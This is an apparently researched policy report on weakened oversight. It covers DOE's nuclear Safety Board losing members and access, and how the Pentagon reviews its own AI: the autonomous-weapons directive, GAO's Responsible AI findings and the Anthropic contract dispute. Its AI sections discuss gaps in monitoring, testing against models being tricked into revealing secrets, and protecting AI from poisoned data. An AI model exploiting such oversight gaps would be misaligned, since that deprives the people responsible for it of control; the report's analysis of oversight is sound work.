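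Others were also pressing for change. Secretary James Watkins had called for a change of culture at the plants, and Congress had given DOE the power to fine contractors. DOE had begun moving corroding fuel out of a basin in Idaho before the board issued Recommendation 94-1. Offenhauer credits pressure from the board for the project to empty Hanford's K-Basins, but her history was prepared under an agreement with the board and relies heavily on its members' accounts.

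The board's influence is clearest where DOE had other plans or had missed a danger. In 1993 DOE was about to close a facility at Los Alamos to save money. It was DOE's last facility for criticality experiments, which help engineers work out how much nuclear material can safely be kept together. The board objected, and DOE kept the facility.

At Hanford, most of the concern had been about the old single-walled waste tanks. The board's questions in 1990 revealed that hydrogen was also building up in some of the newer double-walled tanks, a problem its experts thought might be more serious. Kouts said the board met the day it learned of the hydrogen and questioned DOE the next day. DOE's first plan for the tanks lacked urgency, so the board issued a second recommendation that October.

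The board also improved how DOE took warheads apart at its Pantex plant in Texas. Technicians there had sometimes changed procedures without consulting the laboratory that designed the weapon, and the board persuaded DOE to involve the designers before work began. It also advised DOE to record what experienced workers knew before they retired, and the Y-12 plant built a searchable archive of 239 interviews. These changes probably made the work safer, but nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

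DOE had reasonable concerns about the time and money needed to follow such advice. Managers told Kouts that radiation precautions left a worker in some plutonium buildings only about three useful hours per shift, and money spent on one repair could not be spent on another. But while DOE waited, corroded fuel became harder to handle, old containers got worse, and the people who knew what was in them retired. With Recommendation 94-1, the board was trying to speed DOE up.

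### Dysfunction inside the board

In 2018 two outside assessments found that the board had become less effective in dealing with both DOE and Congress. One came from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, and the other from the NRC's Inspector General, who also audits the board. Both traced much of the problem to hostility among the board members. The members and their staff lost confidence in each other. In 2017 the board scored only about 39 out of 100 for employee engagement and satisfaction.

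GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review of the board's management, found considerable improvement. The board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from GAO, the Inspector General and the National Academy. It had appointed an executive director to run daily operations and had signed an agreement with DOE on how the two should work together. All the members who had served during the 2018 assessment had left, and the engagement score had risen to 70 by 2024.

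The board continued its technical work. In fiscal year 2024 it sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues. In January 2024 it also issued a recommendation on moving radioactive material within Los Alamos, where safety planners had not analyzed accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff.

GAO found that some management problems remained. Almost 60% of the agency's about 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024, because staff had put urgent safety work first. The agency's staffing plan did not specify who should carry it out or by when. The board had also not fully addressed the National Academy's advice to fill its empty seats, but it could not fill them by itself.

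## How the safety board lost members and access

The Safety Board lost much of its influence between 2018 and 2026, even though Congress kept the law that created it and strengthened that law in 2019. DOE restricted what the board's staff could see, and presidents of both parties left seats empty until only one of the five members remained.

### Order 140.1 and the answer from Congress

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, an internal directive on how its employees and contractors should deal with the board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reports that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors. The order also let DOE decide what the board needed to see and denied the board "deliberative" material, the drafts and internal advice officials use before reaching a decision.

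The order also threatened the board's work to protect plant employees. In 2012 the board had advised DOE to decontaminate a building at Savannah River, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the recommended annual limit. ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018) reports that DOE could treat such advice as outside the board's scope under the new order.

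The board, which then had four members, called DOE officials to a public hearing that August. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that the board's staff said they had struggled to get information since May, including documents about a worker's complaint and about safety problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. The officials denied that DOE was changing its approach to safety.

Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing it information. The act also forbade the board to publish protected information, "including deliberative process information", a rule that makes sense only if the board may receive such information. In June 2020, DOE replaced the order with Order 140.1A. GAO later found that parts of the old order had conflicted with the law and long-standing practice, according to HSToday's *DOE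 and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*.

The two agencies still read the new order differently, so a House committee told them to settle their differences in writing. In February 2022, Deputy Secretary David Turk and the board's chair, Joyce Connery, signed a memorandum of understanding. DOE agreed to "fully cooperate" and to restrict access only in limited cases, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Deal Makes Clear DOE to Fully Cooperate With DNFSB Fact Finding*. A supplement that June covered details such as the board's access to site databases. The board reported no refusals for the first half of 2022, and its July 2025 letter to Congress again listed none for the previous six months.

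### Two losses of quorum

The board last had all five members in 2017, according to GAO. In October 2023 a resignation left it with two, one short of a quorum, for the first time in its history. Patricia Lee restored the quorum when she joined in July 2024, but it lasted only until Connery's term ended in January 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, completed his second term on October 18, 2025. That left Lee as the only member, with a term until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

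Both parties share the blame. President Biden let the first lapse continue for nine months and had no successor in place when Connery left. Malone reports in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the Trump White House told the Seattle Times in autumn 2025 that it was interviewing candidates. A year later, the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the White House for not nominating enough members. The Senate added to the delay. Summers and Lee each told GAO that they waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation.

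Two rules about board members' terms made the shortage worse. A five-year term begins when the previous term for that seat expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost nearly two years of hers before she was sworn in. The other rule limits how members can stay after their terms expire. Board officials told GAO that Congress set this limit to remove members who did not cooperate with their colleagues. It has an exception for preserving a quorum, but the board no longer had a quorum by October 2025, so Summers had to leave.

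### What one member can do

GAO calculated that the board lost the power to issue formal recommendations and hold hearings in January 2026, after a year without a quorum. In practice, it had probably been unable to issue recommendations since Summers left, because the law's temporary exception to the quorum requirement requires a second member to agree. Two members had been enough in January 2024, when the board was below quorum and issued its recommendation on moving radioactive material at Los Alamos.

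The board's recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary had to respond to them publicly by a deadline. The board lost this guaranteed response, since a letter from one member does not trigger the duty to respond.

Much of the board's daily work continued. It still had about 110 employees, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs, and it had delegated some of the chairperson's authority before Summers left. During the lapse in federal funding at the start of fiscal year 2026, DOE furloughed most of the federal staff of NNSA, its weapons agency, while contractors continued nuclear operations. DNFSB (2026) reported that its staff kept monitoring that work and found problems that deserved DOE's attention.

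In 2025 DOE officials told GAO that the board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to Lee, some DOE career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests. She replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Her case is strong for requests the board made while it had a quorum. In January 2022, for example, it asked for a yearly report on preventing accidental chain reactions, and DOE missed the January 2026 deadline. DOE has a better argument about new demands from a single member, because the board normally needs three voting members to approve letters making such demands.

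### The memorandum of March 2026

DOE began to limit the board's access by delaying it. In 2025 the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA leaders were considering exempting the laboratory from requirements that included automatic fire suppression. Their own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The leaders conditionally approved it anyway while the board was still waiting, according to the board's January 2026 report to Congress. DOE had not formally refused anything, but the delay kept the board from advising NNSA before it decided.

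On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office, sent field office managers a memorandum with new instructions. Employees who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information, tell the board they needed to review the request, and refer it to headquarters and DOE's lawyers. Employees were not to share draft safety standards at all. Where existing DOE orders differed, the memorandum would override them until DOE rewrote them.

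The officials gave several reasons. Field offices had complained that the board's staff sought more access than the law allows. They wrote that the board is an advisory body with no authority over nonnuclear buildings, nondefense work or the safety of the weapons themselves. They also said DOE had to protect the confidential deliberations of the Secretary and the president. Each reason starts from a real legal limit. A report from the Nevada site, for instance, can cover buildings outside the board's authority.

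DNFSB (2026) responded in an April 29 letter to Secretary of Energy Chris Wright. Lee argued that DOE could not decide what information the board needs, because the law grants access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The memorandum cited the clause that excludes weapon safety but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work. DOE's position on drafts revived one from Order 140.1 that Congress had rejected in 2019. The board's lawyer had raised these objections with DOE and NNSA lawyers in March and had received no reply.

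The board has the stronger argument on drafts and weapons information, because the text of the law addresses both. The boundary between defense and nondefense facilities is harder to draw, but under the memorandum, employees are to withhold information whenever they are uncertain, so the board is denied it in every doubtful case.

DOE's figures suggest a more cooperative relationship, but they cover fiscal year 2025, which ended before most of the restrictions began. DOE's *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) reports that the department supplied over 3,000 documents that year in response to 181 requests and took part in 12 meetings or briefings.

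### What the board could no longer see

On July 10, 2026, Lee wrote to Congress that the board's problems with access were the most significant in its history. The letter, DNFSB (2026), lists eight requests that DOE explicitly refused between January and June. They covered meetings, such as a regular call between NNSA and its sites about safety problems, and documents, including the schedules for the Nevada plutonium experiments and a weekly report from the Y-12 plant. NNSA also refused to release the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at the Pantex warhead plant, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

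The letter lists nine more staff requests that DOE had neither granted nor refused, two of which had become moot. In February NNSA had cut off the board's access to databases at the Nevada site without telling its staff. Another request concerned the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. NNSA met twice with the board's staff about the testers, but the day after the date of the March memorandum it paused its cooperation to consider whether the board had jurisdiction, which left the board unable to complete its review.

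DOE had also stopped sending some reports that it owed the board. One was a yearly account of safety improvements at Savannah River's tritium buildings, which the board had requested as a substitute after DOE rejected its recommendation on those buildings. Another was DOE's response to an investigation into the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex. Workers' allegations had prompted the investigation, and the board had found 19 ways to improve safety there.

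The restrictions affect sites differently depending on whether the board has a resident inspector there. It has them at five sites, including Los Alamos, Pantex and Y-12, and none of the eight refusals bars an inspector from a building. But inspectors need documents to know which job to watch and what its safety plan requires, and a request that a local manager used to grant immediately may now wait for lawyers in Washington. The Nevada site has no resident inspector, so the board depends more on the schedules, databases and meetings that NNSA withdrew there.

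The July letter describes inspectors who know less, which makes their public reports less complete, but it does not say that the reports have stopped. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an August appeal on the website nuclear-news, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says that DOE's restrictions on inspectors mean the public "is no longer informed" about possible dangers. There is also no proof so far that the plants have become more dangerous. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone in 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the board lacked a quorum, though she called the concern "rational".

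The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the missing Nevada records.

### Project Velocity

DOE restricted the board's access while it was trying to make more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Los Alamos is expanding production and DOE is preparing a second site at Savannah River, but the work has been delayed and its costs have risen. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told a House subcommittee that the agency's role in national security was greater than at any time since the Manhattan Project (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). He has also said that NNSA is now "focused on weapons production" (Wilden, 2026, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*).

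In a memorandum of October 17, 2025, DOE set out Project Velocity, an effort to speed up this work by rewriting dozens of rules on safety, construction and oversight. Mark Davis, a deputy director of Los Alamos, said in May 2026 that DOE was reviewing roughly 80 internal orders (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work*, 2026). In August DOE issued revised directives for its laboratories and plants. It said they removed outdated and duplicative requirements without compromising safety, and followed more than 30 years of advice from GAO, Congress and the National Academies (Edwards, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, 2026). NNSA (2026) credited simpler rules with faster approval of a laser upgrade that will help scientists assess the weapons stockpile.

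Critics think the project will cut protections along with paperwork. *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*, by the California community group Tri-Valley CAREs, argues that weaker oversight is especially risky while pit production is growing. Critics can also point to the civilian side of DOE. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) found that the department rewrote its safety directives for a new generation of test reactors and gave them to the companies it regulates before the public could see them. Those rules do not govern the weapons plants, but they reduced requirements for security and environmental protection.

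DOE may be right that many of its orders overlap, but its delay in issuing a new order on nuclear safety analysis raises doubt that clearer rules are its only aim. The Safety Board also wanted clearer rules, and experts from DOE, industry and the board drafted the order in response to the board's Recommendation 2020-1. DOE had promised to issue it by December 2024. In May 2025 it said it could not give a new date until it better understood the changes under way in the department, and the order was still overdue in July 2026.

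The board cannot tell which other changes are harmless. In a March 17 letter, DNFSB (2026) complained that it could not identify which standards to review that year because DOE had changed how it revises them. DOE had stopped using its established system for collecting comments from its own safety experts and the board on draft standards. The board had also asked for a memorandum about removing the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" from all DOE rules. This principle requires plants to reduce exposure even when it is already below the legal limit. DOE had not supplied the memorandum by July, six months after the board's deadline.

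DOE's internal reviewers were also losing capacity. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently added and had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security. The board had asked DOE for briefings every six months on how it would keep its safety oversight adequate and independent as its workforce changed. The first was due in August 2025, but DOE had not held it by July 2026.

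### Which protections held

The protections that lasted needed no action from DOE or the White House. The Secretary could not dismiss Lee, and her fixed term kept the board in existence. The law also required the board to report refused requests to Congress twice a year, and one member could write that report. Without it, outsiders would have known much less about the dispute.

Access depended on DOE's goodwill, because DOE holds the documents and decides whom to invite to its meetings. The law requires the Secretary to put any refusal of a written request in writing, but it sets no penalty for not responding. The April letter gave Wright until May 30 to grant the requests or formally refuse them, and he did neither. The 2022 agreement was just as ineffective once DOE's leaders no longer wanted to follow it.

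The vacancies then made the loss of access harder for the board to contest. In 2018 the board could question DOE officials at a public hearing, and its complaints helped persuade Congress to change the law. In 2026 it had too few members to hold a hearing, and only the president could nominate more. Similar vacancies have weakened the federal board that reviews privacy in counterterrorism programs.

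A regulator that can withhold a permit is in a stronger position. Montoya Bryan reports in *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* that on December 4, 2026, New Mexico's environment department moved to revoke a hazardous waste permit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. The state considers the 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos a significant risk. DOE can contest the decision, but ignoring the state's letter would put the repository's operation at risk.

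## How the Pentagon reviews its own AI

The Pentagon's own lawyers, engineers, testers and senior officials check its AI, and all of them answer to the Secretary of Defense. There is no outside reviewer comparable to the Safety Board. The number of checks a system goes through depends largely on whether the Pentagon considers it an autonomous weapon.

### From proposal to use

The strictest review applies to weapons that choose their own targets. Its rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that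 an operator has selected.

Lawyers must review every new US weapon, with or without AI. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether soldiers can direct it at military targets, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, such as a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them without human approval, needs a preliminary legal review before development and another before troops receive it.

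The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve the drone before formal development begins, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defense authorization act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The three officials consider, among other things, whether the design leaves commanders enough judgment over the use of force and whether there is a plan for testing the drone.

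Testing comes in two stages. In developmental testing, the program office and its contractor check whether the drone meets its specifications, such as whether it can recognize a tank at a given distance in rain. In operational testing, the army's test organization gives the drone to ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions, where an opposing team may jam the drone's radio and cover the tanks with netting.

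A senior panel must then approve the drone a second time before troops can use it in operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief on this panel. After that, the army is responsible for watching how the drone performs, and the directive calls for new tests when the drone's software changes.

If the military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. Some weapons are exempt from the review altogether. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, gives cyber weapons as an example.

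A weapon's category can depend on how soldiers use it as well as on what it can do. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can recognize and track targets by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The boundary is also unclear for groups of targets. If an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation and it scatters before they arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

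Software that only proposes targets usually falls outside the senior review. If a program marks possible tanks in drone footage and an officer chooses which to attack, the officer has selected the target, so the program is not an autonomous weapon. Yet an officer who has only seconds to judge each suggestion may depend on the program almost completely. Just Security warns that autonomy may increasingly lie in networks of systems, which a policy written around individual weapons does not handle well.

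### The rules in force in late 2026

The 2023 directive was apparently still in force in early December 2026. The Pentagon had not publicly announced the update that NSPM-11 required by September 3. The White House also ordered annual reviews of the directive after that date because AI changes so quickly.

The 2023 revision changed little of substance and imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, it expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and a working group to guide programs through the process.

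The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore overstated the rule by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

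Just Security found no reports that US forces had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that they had not. The department does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether US forces have fielded one.

Observers disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. The directive is only Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

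Most other Pentagon rules on AI are also policy. The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2021 it named its program for applying them Responsible AI. In 2022 it issued the Pathway, a plan for the program.

### The operational test office

The Pentagon's most independent internal reviewer of weapons is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because it was concerned that the services were too lenient when judging weapons they wanted to buy. The services usually run the operational tests of major programs themselves, while the office approves their test plans, watches the tests and reports the results to the Secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapons program generally cannot go into full production until the office has reported on its tests.

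The director works outside the offices that develop and buy weapons, but the president appoints the director, who reports to the Secretary. The test office is therefore more independent than a program's own testers but less independent than the Safety Board.

In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 government employees to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Operational testing continued because the services kept their own test organizations. But the office lost about half the employees who could notice when a service had planned an easy test or described a poor result too favorably, as well as the contractors who had supplied much of its technical expertise.

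The Pentagon's 2027 budget request then proposed a further reduction, which would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). These cuts came as the department was trying to field AI faster, which would normally give testers more to examine.

### GAO's study of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the fullest public account of how the Pentagon manages AI safety. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested it in a report on the 2025 defense authorization bill. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. One is Maven, which finds and identifies objects in images and video.

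GAO examined Responsible AI, the program the Pentagon describes as its way to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it and writes its guidance, but the military services and defense agencies have to find the staff and money to carry it out. The Pentagon's 2022 Pathway divided the work into 64 tasks, such as developing tools that help engineers apply the ethical principles at each stage of a system's life.

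As of April 2026, nearly four years into the plan, 29 of those 64 tasks (45%) were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a detailed summary of GAO's findings. Counting tasks is a crude measure because appointing a coordinator counts as much as building a test method. GAO reports that one of the first tasks completed was choosing people to lead Responsible AI in each component.

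CDAO did not have enough people for the rest. A 2023 memorandum gave it ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. CDAO told GAO it was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. The three people supported a program covering 378 reported uses, though the components had staff of their own.

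The small division that held these positions was also supposed to both examine AI carefully and reduce the rules that slow it down. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double mandate, but it also had production targets.

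The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings the components together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own oversight. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that defines roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

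GAO also surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. They were the five armed services within the department, three intelligence or specialist agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities such as reviews.

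According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the six priorities of Responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. A system that worked in testing can fail later when the enemy changes tactics or a supplier updates the model, so a service that does not monitor it may learn of the failure only after an accident.

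Two respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where the military does much of its most sensitive work. The Air Force said companies did not disclose enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. More staff at CDAO would help get the tools onto classified networks, but getting enough information about the models also depends on what the Pentagon's contracts require companies to disclose.

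GAO's study shows that the Pentagon had not finished its own plan or staffed the office in charge of it. GAO did not test any of the systems, so the study does not show that a particular one is unsafe. GAO also cautioned that ten uses cannot represent the whole department.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both, but it may not act quickly. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out. According to DefenseScoop, GAO found in one earlier audit that nobody was responsible for the remaining steps in identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. In another, GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a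 contract.

### CDAO's move down the organization

CDAO also stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, as it had since its creation. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion".

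Feinberg wrote in his memorandum that the move would connect AI research more closely with its use in the field and deliver new capabilities faster. Supporters said it would create an "innovation engine" that could take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, said the force would see the move as a sign that AI was not a priority, whatever the intention.

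Both arguments are about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. The safety problem is that the official who now supervises Responsible AI is also responsible for developing new technology. That official is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Some DOE field offices had a similar arrangement for their safety staff.

### The January 2026 strategy

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Hegseth put the department on a "wartime footing" and told it to become an "AI first" force. He set up seven priority projects, with first demonstrations due by July, and told the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that could waive internal requirements, though not those set by law.

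The 30-day target leaves little time to test a large AI model. Testers can run standard checks in a month, such as whether the model invents facts or reveals secrets when someone tries to trick it. Learning how the model behaves in a particular military job is much harder, because testers have to build realistic exercises and have soldiers use it. Because the risk depends on the job, a month may be enough for a model that summarizes supply reports but not for one that ranks targets.

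The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by Responsible AI, a program set up to apply ethical principles. AI companies usually have usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. According to GAO, the strategy said that Responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

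### The case for moving fast

The Pentagon argues that slow adoption is itself dangerous. According to Hegseth's strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not quite do what its users intend. If an enemy's drones choose targets faster than American crews can respond, people can die because a defense was fielded late, even though no AI system malfunctioned.

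According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in 2025, which can reportedly find and attack targets without help. Ukrainian intelligence says it can work where jamming has cut off its operator. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy could be outdated in six months.

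The Senate Appropriations Committee has made part of the same complaint. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* found that US operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions" for innovative technology. But the committee also blamed years of inadequate defense budgets, which less safety testing would not fix.

The argument is most convincing for defensive systems that replace something clearly worse, such as a gun crew that cannot hit a fast drone. It is weaker for a system that chooses targets on land where civilians live, because a fast mistake there can kill the wrong people. Review can also speed up adoption. The Pathway argued that soldiers hesitate to use AI they do not trust, and that Responsible AI would overcome their hesitation.

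Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, according to Bot Mutiny. An internal memorandum set the command's first deadlines two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on removing those limits, and Anthropic refused.

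The government responded on February 27. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on US systems, and it restricts the use of the company's products in defense contracts. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented".

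The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a company should not have a veto. It said it had no intention of using Claude for illegal surveillance and already had rules for autonomous weapons. It also worried that a supplier could object halfway through an operation that a commander had planned around its model. NSPM-11 later made this position general policy for suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz note that observers largely saw the memorandum's rule on ending contracts as a response to Anthropic.

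Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy large amounts of data on people's movements and web browsing, which AI can combine into a detailed picture of someone's life. Anthropic said it supported the military's other uses of Claude and that its two limits had not prevented any mission so far.

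The Pentagon had the better argument about who should set the limits, since voters cannot remove a company's managers. But its reply on autonomous weapons relied on Directive 3000.09, which it can waive or rewrite. If the law has few rules about a use, "any lawful use" leaves the decision mostly to the department. Anthropic's argument about reliability was also a technical claim that independent testers could have examined, but no outside body had the authority to do so. The two sides therefore fought over it as a contract dispute.

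A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for safety review. A company may not be able to see how soldiers use its model on a classified network, and it can change its terms for commercial reasons. The Pentagon can also turn to a competitor. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work, which it said included its own safeguards.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had used two laws. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the label under the second law while it considered the case. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear its challenge, according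 to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation. Both cases concern whether the government punished a supplier lawfully, so neither court is deciding whether Claude is safe enough for a weapon.

### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after the break with Anthropic. The admiral in charge of US forces in the region said that AI tools helped staff sort through large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions on what to strike. Tools used this way are decision support, which does not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons.

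Much of what the public has heard goes beyond the official record. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has not published an account of which model did what, so Claude's role could have been anything from summarizing intelligence to ranking targets.

AI's role in the war's most notorious error is similarly uncertain. Early in the campaign, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI, but the public evidence does not establish that an AI system proposed the school as a target or failed to catch the mistake. Human analysts working from the same old record could have made the same error.

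An investigator would need the software's logs to determine whether an AI tool was involved. If one was, the investigator would want to know how long an officer had to check each target and whether the tool showed the age of its data. If not, the lesson would be about keeping target lists current. The 2023 directive does not require the Pentagon to share such logs with anyone outside the department.

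### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly responded by asking the Pentagon to write standards and report on them. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. This table lists the four most relevant to safety review among those that Basumallik and colleagues highlight.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the congressional defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why | Within 30 days of each waiver |
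| 1513 | Develop a framework to protect AI from tampering, poisoned data and insiders | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major AI systems | June 1, 2027, and January 1, 2028 |
| 1535 | Have a committee of senior officials report on how to govern advanced AI | January 31, 2027 |

The waiver rule is the most direct check on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified notice, which may have a classified annex, describing the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. Congress receives this notice only after the Pentagon has granted the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends the waiver. Earlier acts require a briefing whenever the directive changes and, until 2029, annual reports on the lethal autonomous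 weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

Section 1533 comes closest to a general safety review, but it works slowly. If a company released a model on January 1, 2027, the Pentagon would aim to have it in use within 30 days. The standard for assessing it would not be due until June, and the law would not require an assessment until January 2028, eleven months after deployment. That requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting tool used by 40 officers might never be assessed, although its errors could do far more harm than those of an office assistant with 50,000 users. CDAO leads the team that writes the standard, and Congress set no minimum level of performance.

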